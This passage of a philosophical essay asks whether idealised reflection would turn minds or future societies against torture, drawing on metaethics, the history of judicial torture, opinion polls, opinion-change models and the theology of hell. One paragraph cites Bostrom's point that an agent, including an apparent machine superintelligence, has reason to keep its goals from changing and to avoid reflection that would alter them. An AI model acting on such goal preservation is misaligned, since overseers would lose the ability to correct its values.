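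As Petersen recounts, Street tried to imagine such a person in detail. Her Hortense books surgery for a Tuesday with less anaesthetic, to save a little money. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there, and her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. Hortense is working against her own future decisions, which looks like a failure of coherence. Street then changed the case to a person who feels pain on Tuesdays but is calmly indifferent to it, and argued that this person is coherent and makes no mistake. Richard Chappell disagreed with her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) and proposed another way of understanding the example.

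Neither version of the case counts much against Caligula, because his aim doesn't change at midnight and he doesn't need to hire anyone to make himself carry it out. Those who find him irrational have to object to the aim itself.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit imagines a man who knows he will be in agony tomorrow and, even after thinking about it clearly, has no desire to avoid it. If all reasons came from desires, he would have no reason to avoid it. Parfit found this unbelievable and concluded that what agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it, whatever he wants. If what agony is like gives reasons, then a victim's agony also gives Caligula a reason to end it, even though he has no wish to.

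An egoist could accept the claim about his own agony and reject its extension to other people's. Someone who follows Street would reject both, though she could add that a creature who did not mind a sensation would hardly be in agony. Caligula's victims do mind, but the argument is most persuasive to people who already find it obvious that the victims' suffering matters, and Caligula does not find it obvious.

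Even if Parfit is right, Caligula may have a reason to stop and never recognise it. Parfit hoped that people would largely agree about morality under ideal conditions, but the claim about agony doesn't show that they would.

### Whether a superintelligence would find the moral truth

A realist, who thinks that moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes, might hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see the truths that Caligula misses. This would protect people only if those truths condemned torture, intelligence helped the mind find them, and the mind acted on what it found. In 1998, Bostrom doubted that finding moral truths would lead a mind to act on them. More recent work has challenged the idea that reflection tracks moral truth at all.

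Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate the challenge with an example. If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief could still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. Street (2006) argued that our values are in a similar position. Natural selection did much to shape them, and she saw no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. So it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

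A superintelligence that learned morality from us would have the same problem. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not obviously help. Dale and Saad note that choosing that instruction also rests on a value judgment, and that the most ambitious form of the argument undermines all value judgments. They also say that these arguments are extremely controversial and that the ones against all our values at once are arguably the least plausible.

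The narrower arguments could change opinions about torture in opposite directions. Philosophers have tried to debunk retribution, the preference for one's own species, and rules that forbid certain acts regardless of their results. A mind that accepted the first two arguments would lose a common reason for torturing people and a common excuse for hurting animals. If it accepted the argument against rules, it would lose one of the main objections to torturing someone for a good enough end.

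Petersen makes a different case for optimism, based on coherence. Nobody can program a complicated goal into a machine in full detail. Even the goal of maximising paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long. So the machine has to learn its final goal. But if it tests possible final goals against some other goal, that other goal is already its final one. Petersen proposes that the machine instead look for overall coherence among its beliefs and its possible goals.

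He then argues that a coherent planner must cooperate with its own future selves, which Hortense fails to do. Software can copy itself and split, so a machine would find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Looking back, it would also find no sharp line between itself and its designers, or between their goals and other people's. It would therefore work out its own goals by seeking coherence among everyone's, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

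The blurred lines are a problem for an egoist, who needs a clear difference between himself and others. They are less of a problem for a Caligula who is already impartial, in that he wants as much suffering as possible in the world and doesn't care whose it is. Petersen could better reply that a machine Caligula would have to learn a complicated goal, since "suffering" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip". But the machine could learn exactly what suffering is without coming to dislike it.

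Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thought each of his premises plausible, but the argument depends on all of them being true. He also admitted that it fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to need no learning.

### When one person could reach several conclusions

Even one person's reflection may have several possible end points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls accepted that a person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection may affect where she stops. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

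A toy model shows how the order in which someone hears arguments could permanently affect her view. Views about torture range from −1, total rejection, to +1, total approval, and she starts at 0. An argument moves her only if its conclusion lies within 0.6 of her current view, in which case she moves halfway towards it. One argument concludes at +0.6 and another at −0.6. If she hears the argument for torture first, she moves to +0.3. The opposing conclusion is now 0.9 away and has no effect on her, while each repetition of the first argument moves her closer to +0.6. If she had heard the opposing argument first, she would have ended up near −0.6.

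An ideal reasoner shouldn't ignore an argument because its conclusion is far from her current views. But she judges its strength partly by those views, which earlier arguments have changed. According to the encyclopedia, she could learn about order effects and compensate for them. She might, for instance, imagine hearing the arguments in every order and trust only the conclusions that were the same every time. That would be cautious, but it might leave her with no conclusion on some questions about torture.

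David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related problem for ideal advisor theories in the mid-1990s. The advisor is supposed to be fully informed, which includes knowing what it is like to live different lives. But some experiences are possible only before others. Someone who has spent a century as a torturer cannot find out what it is like never to have known cruelty. If we wipe the advisor's memory between lives, it becomes unclear who is comparing them. Experience also changes people, so the advisor's final character will depend on what she went through. An advisor who knew what a thousand years of torture is like might be too damaged for anyone to want her advice.

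Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* argues that there are many ways of idealising the same person, and that facts about the person may not single out one as authoritative. She may have to choose which idealised self to listen to. If she finds that some versions of herself would come to approve of torture, she can decline to follow them, but a cruel person such as Caligula can also decline to follow any version of himself that turns out kind.

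### Why the argument works in both directions

The coherent Caligula shows that a well-informed and consistent mind could approve of torture, but not that reflection would lead a future society to accept it. Facts and consistency do not settle what anyone must care about, so Caligula can reflect and stay cruel. A woman who wants above all that nobody should suffer can be just as well informed and consistent, and the same reflection would not make her cruel.

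Even if reflection never corrected cruelty, it could still erode kindness. To show that this happens, someone would have to name a fact that kind people have missed or a conflict among their values. Ordinary kind people often have such conflicts. Many who hate torture also think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or that preventing a great harm can justify a smaller one. When they notice the conflict, they could give up either view, and only an argument about desert or consequences could show which they should keep.

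The claim that reflection guarantees the acceptance of torture requires values to converge as strongly as Smith says they do, but on cruelty. A kind person with coherent values is a counterexample to that claim, just as Caligula is a counterexample to the claim that reflection guarantees the rejection of torture.

Most people today reject torture for fun, and some approval of cruelty rests on mistakes that reflection could remove, such as a belief that the victims feel less than we do. Reflection that starts from today's values and beliefs therefore seems more likely to reduce that sort of cruelty than to spread it, but a post-singularity society might start from different ones.

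An agent might also never reflect in this way. Petersen cites Bostrom's point that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent them from changing. Caligula would therefore avoid reflection that threatened to make him kind, just as the kind woman would avoid reflection that threatened to make her cruel. Her refusal looks sensible given Arbital's example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder 12-year-olds in secret. The fact that you would approve of the murders after taking the pill is not a good reason to take it. But she would still have to distinguish arguments that would teach her something from those that would only change her values as the pill would. Arbital bases that distinction on conditions that the person would endorse, and Caligula would endorse different conditions from hers.

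## How attitudes to torture have changed in practice

Nobody has observed a society reflecting under ideal conditions, but European history is a natural place to check whether knowledge turns people against torture. European courts routinely tortured suspects for about five hundred years, then stopped during a period when knowledge was growing quickly. The later history is less encouraging, and since 2001 pollsters have found approval of torture rising in several countries.

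### How careful judges came to use the rack

Until the thirteenth century, a European court could settle a doubtful case by ordeal. The accused might carry a hot iron, and the court read God's verdict in how the burn healed. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a Catholic Church assembly, banned ordeals, which left the decision to human judges. Jurists did not trust judges to guess, so under Roman-canon law, which combined Roman and Church law, a court could impose the full penalty for a serious crime only if there were two eyewitnesses to the act or the accused confessed.

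Suppose a woman is killed in her house. A neighbour sees a man leave with a bloody knife, and officers find her jewels under his bed, but nobody saw the killing. However obvious the man's guilt, the judge cannot sentence him to death without a confession. But the evidence is strong enough for the judge to order torture. If the man confesses on the rack, he has to repeat the confession later in court. If he takes it back and offers no convincing evidence in his favour, the judge may send him to the rack again.

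Friedman's *The Origin of the Law of Torture* quotes the legal historian John Langbein, who wrote in 1978 that no Western legal system had ever made "a more valiant effort to perfect its safeguards" than the one that came to use torture. Langbein thought the jurists had made the safeguards too strict. A court that followed them could convict people who committed crimes openly or repented, but not an unrepentant murderer who worked in secret. He argued that no society will tolerate that for long, and that courts turned to torture so they could convict such people.

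People can come to endorse torture without holding cruel values. These jurists did so by taking very seriously a principle most people still hold, that courts must not punish the innocent.

European states abolished judicial torture over about a century. Frederick II of Prussia ended most of it in 1740 and the rest by 1754. Austria followed in 1776, seven years after Maria Theresa issued a criminal code that still provided for it. France abolished it in two steps, in 1780 and 1788. Russia followed in 1801 and Spain in 1808, while a few small German and Swiss states kept it longer.

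### Why the courts stopped

The traditional explanation for the end of legal torture is that philosophers persuaded people it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Cesare Beccaria's attack of 1764 the classic denunciation of legalised torture, and Krey, in a history of German criminal law, credits the Enlightenment with ending both torture and the witch trials. Beccaria, a Milanese reformer, argued that a court doesn't need a suspect's confession if his guilt is certain, and may be torturing an innocent man if it isn't. He added that torture mostly tests stamina, since a tough criminal can hold out and go free while a frail innocent person confesses.

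Anyone could follow this reasoning, and reflection on it may have persuaded the rulers of Europe, but something else must explain why they accepted it when they did. Frederick acted twenty-four years before Beccaria published. Augustine had already complained in the fifth century that judges torture innocent people because they don't know whether they are guilty, and rulers ignored that argument for well over a thousand years. The dilemma also doesn't rule out torturing someone whose guilt is certain. Beccaria had other arguments against cruel punishments, but this one concerns only torture used to find out who committed a crime.

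Lynn Hunt, in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), gives more weight to feeling. Novels written as letters, such as Richardson's *Pamela* and Rousseau's *Julie*, let readers spend hundreds of pages following the thoughts of a servant or a young woman with little power. Hunt argues that this taught readers to see strangers as people with inner lives like their own, and that many then found torture unbearable. She also discusses Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant whom a court in Toulouse condemned in 1762 for supposedly murdering his son. Executioners tortured him and broke him on the wheel. Voltaire at first attacked the religious bigotry behind the verdict, and turned against judicial torture itself only a few years later.

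It is hard to say whether Hunt's readers were reflecting. They arguably learned something true, that a servant suffers as a duchess does, in which case knowledge made them kinder. Or the novels may only have trained a habit of sympathy, and then other books could train a different one. Hunt's explanation is also hard to test, because historians can't measure how much empathy people had in 1700.

Langbein (1977), in *Torture and the Law of Proof*, dismissed the story about the philosophers as a fairy tale. He argued that courts in the major European states had been using torture less and less since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, well before any of them abolished it. Medieval law let a judge impose a lesser, "extraordinary" punishment when the evidence of guilt was convincing but fell short of full proof. Judges could use this rule much more once states had developed forced labour,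 transportation overseas and imprisonment as punishments for serious crime. A judge could now send the man with the jewels under his bed to years of hard labour on the circumstantial evidence alone. Maria Theresa's code of 1769 let judges do this both when the evidence was too weak to justify torture and when torture had failed to produce a confession.

If Langbein is right, rulers abolished torture when they had mostly stopped needing it, and moral growth may have had little to do with the change. England fits his account well. English juries could convict on circumstantial evidence, and torture never became a regular part of English criminal procedure, even though crowds there gathered to watch executioners disembowel traitors.

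However, Langbein's explanation covers only torture used to get evidence. European states also gave up breaking on the wheel and other agonising executions, which count as torture on the broader definition, mostly between the late eighteenth and the mid-nineteenth century. New rules of evidence can't explain that change. Prisons and labour camps gave states an alternative, but their availability doesn't explain why states preferred them. Disuse also doesn't explain why rulers explicitly abolished judicial torture.

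The three explanations are more compatible than the disagreements between their proponents suggest. As courts came to need torture less, rulers had less reason to ignore the arguments and feelings against it. This offers only limited hope that reflection will protect future victims, because it suggests that moral arguments against torture succeed mainly when nobody loses much by accepting them. A society that could read a suspect's memories would not need torture to get confessions and would probably find it easy to condemn torture for that purpose, but it might still want to torture people for some other reason.

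### Torture after abolition

States went back to torture in the twentieth century, mostly without writing it back into law. Stalin's police used it to extract confessions, and French soldiers used it in Algeria. A 2000 Amnesty International report on torture opened with the arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former ruler, in London in October 1998, and said his name was a byword for torture to millions of people. There are many cases in ordinary policing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that police in India frequently torture thieves to find out where they have hidden stolen goods.

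Darius Rejali, in *Torture and Democracy* (2007), traced the spread of torture techniques that leave few marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing and some uses of water. He argued that police and soldiers in democracies pioneered many of these because journalists, judges and later human rights monitors were looking for scars. Torturers who avoid leaving scars expect people to object if they find out, so these techniques are evidence of both cruelty among officials and public disapproval of it. A government that tortured openly would be a more worrying sign of how moral opinion was changing, even if it tortured fewer people.

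After the attacks of September 2001, American officials avoided the disapproval of torture in another way, by narrowing the definition of the word. A Justice Department memorandum of August 2002 argued that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. Someone who accepted this definition could approve of very harsh interrogations and still condemn "torture". Future people could change what they permit in the same way, without anyone noticing that their morals had changed.

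### What people tell pollsters

The longest international comparison comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its 1999 *People on War Report* drew on interviews with 12,860 people in twelve war-torn countries, national samples of 750 to 1,009 people in France, Russia, Britain and the United States, and a survey in Switzerland. In the war-torn countries, 62% said nobody may torture prisoners, even to get important information, and 31% said torture was allowed. In the United States, 32% said it was allowed. In Switzerland, 79% said prisoners could not be tortured.

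Between June and September 2016, pollsters repeated the 1999 survey for the International Committee of the Red Cross's *People on War* (2016), asking over 17,000 adults in 16 countries, "Can a captured enemy combatant be tortured to obtain important military information?" 36% said yes and 48% said no. In 1999, according to the Red Cross, 28% said yes and 66% said no.

Opposition fell by 18 points, while approval rose by only 8. The share of people who did not know or would not answer rose by the other 10. Many people seem to have become less sure that torture is unacceptable without deciding that it is acceptable.

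Approval of torture rose noticeably in some rich and peaceful countries. VOA reports that 46% of Americans approved in 2016, up from 32% in 1999, and that 50% of Israelis did. According to Swissinfo, about a fifth of people in Switzerland now thought torture was justified to extract military information. Nation's *Red Cross survey shows surging acceptance of torture in conflict* reports the highest figure, 70% in Nigeria.

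Living through a war doesn't consistently make people more or less accepting of torture. Only 14% of Ukrainians and 16% of Afghans called torture "part of war", which the World Economic Forum (2016) took as a sign that people in war-ravaged countries respond more humanely. But Nigeria was also at war and didn't fit this pattern, and the Red Cross found more approval of torturing captured fighters in the conflict-affected countries than elsewhere.

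People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2016 interviewers asked whether torture is wrong or part of war, 66% said it is wrong. Only 48% ruled out torturing a captured fighter for information, so at least 18% of the sample called torture wrong but did not rule it out in that case. They may have been confused, or they may have believed that torture is a great evil which an emergency can sometimes justify.

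The Red Cross then told everyone who approved that the United Nations convention bans torture and that their own country had ratified it. This was a small test of whether learning a relevant fact changes people's minds. About 37% changed theirs, though some may only have wanted to please the interviewer. Another 44% still thought torture sometimes acceptable, and 15% thought it always acceptable. Ignorance about the harm can't explain much of the remaining approval, because when the Red Cross listed possible effects of torture, such as lasting scars on the victim, only 4% of respondents chose "none of the above".

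In an Australian survey reported by the ICRC, 23% of respondents thought it acceptable to torture an enemy soldier for information, and 21% thought it acceptable for someone to torture an Australian soldier for the same purpose. If most of these are the same people, their view is at least consistent, and pointing out that the victim could be one of their own would not change their minds.

Pew Research Center polls also show a rise in American support for torture. Pew asked whether torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information is often, sometimes, rarely or never justified. In 2004, 43% chose "often" or "sometimes", and in 2011, 53% did. In a 2015 survey of 38 countries, 58% of Americans said governments could be justified in torturing terrorism suspects to learn about possible attacks. When Pew asked in late 2016 whether torture was acceptable under any circumstances in fighting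 terrorism, Americans split almost evenly. Younger people are not obviously more opposed. In 2019 the Red Cross surveyed more than 16,000 adults in their twenties and early thirties in 16 countries, and 37% still accepted torture in some circumstances after hearing about the UN Convention against Torture.

Part of the change in these numbers could come from asking different populations, since only ten of the countries and territories in the 2016 Red Cross survey were also in the 1999 one. Respondents answered online in some places and face to face in others, and the Red Cross says the 2016 survey is not an academic study. Still, the American figures rose in two separate series. Approval of torture rose among some of the best-informed populations in history, which counts against the view that it steadily falls as people become better informed.

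All these questions, however, are about torturing enemies or terrorists who have useful information. No pollster found people becoming more accepting of torture for amusement, but it seems none asked about it.

### A model of which opinions gain ground

In 2019, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues proposed that the direction in which moral opinion on an issue changes depends on the kinds of argument people can give for each side. This could help explain why approval of torture might rise while other moral opinions become more liberal.

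One theory of how moral opinions change starts from the finding that liberals respond mostly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives respond to those and also to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. An argument about harm can therefore persuade people in both groups, while an argument about purity persuades mainly conservatives. If people keep talking to one another, the side with better harm and fairness arguments should slowly gain supporters in both groups, and the bigger its advantage, the faster this should happen.

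A stripped-down version shows how the drift works. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a position, *a* the chance that an opponent adopts it in a given year, and *b* the chance that a supporter abandons it. The yearly change in *p* is

a(1 − p) − bp.

If a is 3%, b is 1% and a fifth of people hold the position now, support grows by 2.2 percentage points in the first year. Growth then slows, and support settles at a/(a + b), which is 75%. The minority never disappears, because a few people keep switching the other way.

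To estimate the advantage, the researchers gave people various moral positions and asked which kinds of argument support them. In later work the team calculated the advantage of being for something as

[H(for) − H(against) + F(for) − F(against)] / 2,

where H and F measure, from 0 to 1, how well arguments about harm and fairness apply to each side.

The researchers compared these ratings with 44 years of answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives the number of issues as 74. The team reported that its predictions were highly accurate. Positions with the advantage were more popular among liberals and gained support over time among both liberals and conservatives. Those with a larger advantage gained support faster. Support for gay rights rose quickly because the arguments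 for it are about fairness, while many of those against it are about authority and purity. Opinion on abortion barely changed because both sides can appeal to harm.

Explaining old data is easier than predicting new data, so the team also published forecasts for the 2020 round of the survey before the results came out, and for the decade up to 2030. Other studies tested the assumptions:

- Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, found that the ratings do not depend much on whom one asks.
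- Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could move both camps, while the more conservative kinds mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* quotes Strimling describing this as a tilt built into debate.
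- Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) used two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents, to see whether people who discuss politics more hold more liberal moral opinions. Among liberals they do. Among conservatives the researchers found little connection.

The last result is some evidence against the idea that discussion also moves conservatives, only more slowly, since one would then expect at least some sign of it among the conservatives who talk most. The study also can't show whether discussion changed the liberals' opinions or people with those opinions enjoy discussing them.

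The model's prediction about torture depends on what the torture is for. Nearly everyone can see the harm argument against torturing someone for fun, and there is almost no argument for allowing it. Suppose, using invented but plausible ratings, that harm arguments score 0.95 for opposing such torture and 0.05 for allowing it, and that fairness arguments score 0.80 and 0.05. Opposition then has a very large advantage of 0.825, so the model predicts that support for torturing people for fun will stay tiny or shrink.

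Torturing a prisoner to stop a bombing is different. The prisoner's pain is a harm, but so are the deaths the bomb would cause. A supporter can add that it is unfair for innocent people to die to spare a guilty man. If opposition is rated 0.85 for harm and 0.60 for fairness, and support is rated 0.80 and 0.45, opposition has an advantage of only 0.10. Opinion should then drift very slowly, and a frightening event that makes one side's arguments more vivid could easily push it the other way. That fits the American polls after 2001, but because the ratings are made up, this is an illustration and not a test.

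The model also relies on public argument. Strimling said in Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective* that people have to be discussing a question for opinion on it to change. A government that tortured in secret, or banned discussion of torture, would keep people from hearing the harm argument. Even in an open debate, that argument would do little to protect victims whom most people believed incapable of suffering.

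Even where the model predicts well, it describes only which arguments spread, and bad arguments about harm can spread as well as good ones. Its success would be some evidence that ordinary debate pushes people away from gratuitous cruelty, but much weaker evidence about what they would think after the long and careful reflection that CEV calls for.

### How far the record reaches

The history of abolition is closer to one case than to a dozen separate ones, because the rulers of Prussia, Austria, Russia and France read many of the same books, corresponded with the same philosophers and imitated each other's reforms. If their shared culture had developed differently, they might all have kept torture. The model of opinion change has a similar limitation, since its main evidence comes from one country over less than half a century.

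None of these people were reflecting ideally. Frederick II was busy governing a kingdom, and someone who answers a pollster may have thought about torture for ten seconds. After a week of honest argument, a person might give up his approval of torture, or he might discover that he had better reasons for it than he thought. The 37% who changed their minds on hearing about the convention suggest that some of this approval is shallow, but opposition could be shallow too, since a few years of fear about terrorism eroded some of the opposition in the United States.

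People's actions also differ from their stated views, in both directions. The Red Cross told its survey respondents in 2016 that 159 countries had ratified the ban on torture, but some of those governments torture people anyway. Most of the Americans who told Pew that torture can be justified would be horrified to have to carry it out or watch it. Neither gap would necessarily persist after a singularity. If machines did the torturing out of sight, a society would never have to find out whether its members could bear to do it or watch it themselves.

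## Torture as deserved punishment

Of all the reasons a future society might have for endorsing torture, the belief that some people deserve it has the most precedent, although pollsters usually ask about torturing prisoners for information. For well over a thousand years, many learned Christians and Muslims taught that some wrongdoers deserve endless torment. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not their suffering does any good. Most modern retributivists oppose torture, and nobody has to enjoy cruelty to hold the view.

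### The defence of endless punishment

A human life contains only a finite amount of wrongdoing, so Christian theologians had to explain how anyone could deserve an infinite punishment. Their best-known explanation appears in the *Summa Theologiae* of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in a supplement that his followers compiled from his earlier work after he died. It runs roughly as follows:

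1. A punishment should be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence.
2. The greater the being someone offends against, the more serious the offence.
3. God is infinitely great.
4. Every mortal sin, a grave sin that cuts the sinner off from God, is an offence against God.
5. So every mortal sin is infinitely serious and deserves an infinite punishment.
6. A finite creature cannot suffer with infinite intensity.
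7. So the punishment has to be infinite in length.

Aquinas supported step 2 by pointing out that it is worse to strike a head of state than a private citizen. In the 1730s the American preacher Jonathan Edwards reached the same conclusion from the idea of obligation. He argued that we ought to love and obey a being in proportion to how lovely and great it is, so our obligation to God is infinite, and so is the fault of breaking it.

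Aquinas also had an argument for eternal punishment that does not assume the offence is infinite. He held that mortal sin destroys the sinner's love of God and that nothing restores it after death. Because this disorder lasts forever, the punishment does too. When critics objected that sins are brief, he replied that courts have never matched the length of a punishment to the length of the crime, as with murder, which may take only a moment.

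The supplement then says that the saints in heaven will see the suffering of the damned perfectly, so that they enjoy their own happiness more and thank God for it. They won't pity the damned, because pity makes sense only where one could reasonably want the suffering to end. They will rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, though not in the pain as such.

These saints know far more than living people and have become much better than they were. So Aquinas was describing something close to a society of people with extrapolated values, and he was confident that its members would approve of eternal torture.

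### Finite wrongs and infinite penalties

One objection to eternal punishment is that no human does infinite harm. Suppose a dictator murdered a hundred million people and deserves a thousand years of agony for each of them. His deserved punishment would end after a hundred billion years, about seven times the age of the universe, but an eternal punishment would continue forever. Even a very harsh retributivist would have to release him after those hundred billion years if they counted only the harm to human victims.

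So the argument depends heavily on step 2, which was easier to believe when the penalty for a blow depended on the victim's rank. Modern legal systems mostly don't treat an assault on a duke as worse than one on a cleaner. A defender can reply that killing a human is worse than killing a beetle, so it does matter what kind of being the victim is. But killing a human is worse at least partly because the human loses more, and in traditional theology nobody can harm God.

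How much a person deserves to suffer also depends on how well he understood what he was doing. The philosopher and priest Marilyn McCord Adams imagined a parent who tells a three-year-old not to touch the brightly coloured knobs on a stove, then leaves the child beside it in a room full of explosive gas. If the child turns a knob, we mostly blame the parent. Adams thought humans understand God and eternity no better than the child understands gas.

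Some defenders answer that the damned go on sinning in hell and so keep earning punishment. This removes the need for an infinite offence, but it changes the doctrine, because the damned would then suffer forever for what they do in hell. Someone who stopped sinning there would presumably deserve to leave.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that critics of religion had been too polite about hell. In *Divine Evil*, which Philip Kitcher completed from Lewis's outline and published in 2007, he observed that philosophers usually ask why God fails to prevent evils such as wars and diseases. If the traditional doctrine of hell is true, God also inflicts an evil infinitely worse than all of those put together. Lewis thought this raised a question about God's worshippers too. He imagined Fritz, who admires Hitler but has never hurt anyone. We think Fritz is a worse man for his admiration, and Lewis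 asked why we should judge people who admire an eternal torturer differently.

A believer can reply that Fritz admires someone who murdered innocent people, whereas God punishes only the guilty. Lewis's comparison therefore works only if the damned do not deserve their punishment. It adds little to the case against step 2, but it does show that if the case succeeds, a great many otherwise decent people have, on Lewis's view, already endorsed the worst torture imaginable.

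His criticism doesn't apply to universalists, who believe that God will eventually save everyone. Origen defended a version of this view in the third century, and recent defenders include Thomas Talbott and David Bentley Hart. Talbott argues that nobody who truly loves her daughter could be perfectly happy in heaven while knowing that her daughter was in torment. Aquinas would say that the mother's will now agrees with God's, so she no longer wants her daughter's suffering to end. Talbott thinks this would make her less loving, and it's hard to see why heaven should do that.

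### How belief in hell declined

The historian D. P. Walker, in *The Decline of Hell* (1964), traced doubts about eternal torment among seventeenth-century writers. Many of the doubters kept quiet because they thought that fear of hell kept ordinary people honest. Thomas Burnet, an English clergyman, wrote down his own doubts in Latin and did not want anyone to translate them. (Using punishment as a threat is a different argument from desert, and it works just as well if hell is empty.)

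Openly denying that punishment after death is endless was risky for a long time. King's College London dismissed the theologian F. D. Maurice in 1853 for questioning it. In 1864 the highest court for English church cases held that clergy could lawfully hope for the eventual pardon of the wicked. By 1995 a Church of England doctrine commission was describing hell as non-existence, and in 1999 Pope John Paul II called it the state of those who freely and definitively separate themselves from God.

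Many people still believe in hell. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who do fell from 71% in 2001 to 59% in 2023. The Pew Research Center, which asks a slightly different question, found 55% in 2023–24. In Britain the figure was about a quarter in 2022. In a 2021 Pew survey, about half of all American adults said that people in hell definitely or probably suffer physically.

These figures don't measure endorsement, since someone can believe that hell exists without approving of it. But anyone who believes that a perfectly just God torments people forever has to think that the torment is just.

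### What centuries of theology show about reflection

The theologians who defended hell were familiar with ethics, and many thought about it for most of their lives. Anyone who expects careful thought to turn people against torture has to explain why it took so long to turn theologians against the idea of hell.

The theologians' approval rested largely on their beliefs that God exists, that scripture reports what God will do, and that the soul lives forever. If these factual beliefs are false, extrapolation should remove the approval that depends on them. Their churches had also settled the answer in advance and often punished people who disagreed, so much of the theologians' reasoning looks like an attempt to justify a conclusion they already had to accept.

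The universalists are better evidence about moral reflection, because they kept the same God, the same scriptures and most of the factual claims, but rejected endless torment. Many of them say that endless torture seemed incompatible with goodness, so they looked for another reading of the texts. It is encouraging that a moral judgment led them to correct a doctrine, although a believer in the traditional hell would call this wishful thinking.

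Even so, correcting the facts might end belief in hell without changing the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Someone who learns that there is no God learns that nobody is punishing the worst murderers in history. He may conclude that justice does not require this punishment, or that people will have to carry it out themselves. Laurin, Shariff, Henrich and Kay reported some evidence for the second reaction in 2012. In their experiments, believers who had been thinking about a powerful God who intervenes in the world were less willing to punish cheats at their own expense, as if they were leaving it to him. Studies that rely on such reminders have often failed to replicate, so this result may not hold up. But if the finding is right, religion has restrained human punishers as well as encouraging them.

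A society could also accept step 2 without religion. A post-singularity society might contain minds as far above ours as ours are above a beetle's, and its members might think that wronging one of these minds is correspondingly worse than wronging a human. Since no such mind would be infinitely great, the argument would not justify endless punishment, but it could justify an extremely long one.

### Whether anyone could deserve hell

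If knowledge is going to undermine desert itself, the likeliest way is by changing what people believe about free will. Galen Strawson has argued since the 1980s that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. He explained the kind of responsibility he meant by referring to hell. If we had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of us. His argument is short:

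1. You do what you do because of the way you are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you would have to be ultimately responsible for the way you are.
3. To be responsible for the way you are, you would have to have chosen it.
4. You would have made that choice because of the way you were before, so you would have to be responsible for that too, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible.

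Even if some events in the brain are random, a person is no more responsible for them than for events that his genes and upbringing caused.

Compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if earlier causes determine every choice, usually reject step 2. They hold that a murderer is responsible if he understood what he was doing and acted on his own values, however he came to have them. On this view, even someone who knew everything about the brain could keep the idea of desert. About 59% of the philosophers who answered a large professional survey in 2020 accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. But a compatibilist can think a murderer deserves blame, or even prison, and still find it absurd that anyone could deserve eternal torment for acting on a character he did not choose.

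### Experiments on neuroscience and punishment

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people become less retributive when they learn about the causes of behaviour. In the first of four studies reported in *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014), 244 Americans answered questions online. Those who believed more strongly in free will gave more support to punishing criminals because they deserve it (a standardised coefficient of 0.24), but no more support to punishing them because of the good it does.

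In the second study, an experiment, forty-six students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read one arguing that free will is an illusion, and the others read one about something else. Everyone then sentenced an imaginary man who had beaten someone to death. The researchers stipulated that he would first complete a two-year treatment that made him almost certain not to reoffend, and that keeping him in prison any longer would deter nobody, so any extra prison time would be purely for what he had done. Students who had read the argument against free will chose about five extra years on average, and the others chose about ten. The groups' averages on the seven-step sentencing scale were 0.82 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.82), which is a large effect by the usual conventions.

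In the third study, 88 students read either magazine-style articles on brain imaging, which never mentioned free will, or articles on nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who read about the brain gave shorter sentences (*d* = 0.45) and blamed the man less.

The fourth study followed students through ten-week university courses. Sentences became shorter among 34 people taking neuroscience (*d* = 0.44) and slightly, but not significantly, shorter among those taking geography. The difference between the two classes was far from significant (*p* = .64), so the study doesn't establish that neuroscience was the cause. Students with better grades in neuroscience didn't change more, though those who felt they had learned more about the brain did become more lenient. The journal later published a *Corrigendum* to the paper, so anyone relying on the exact figures should check them against it.

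Later work gives the idea less support. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Jonathan Schooler worked on both this paper and the 2014 one. The researchers found that reading or watching material against free will weakens belief in it, but only by 0.29 standard deviations, and the effect seems to fade within a single session. In the nine experiments that measured punishment, it fell by an average of 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.07). No reduction remained after the researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, although they warned that nine experiments are too few for the correction to be reliable.

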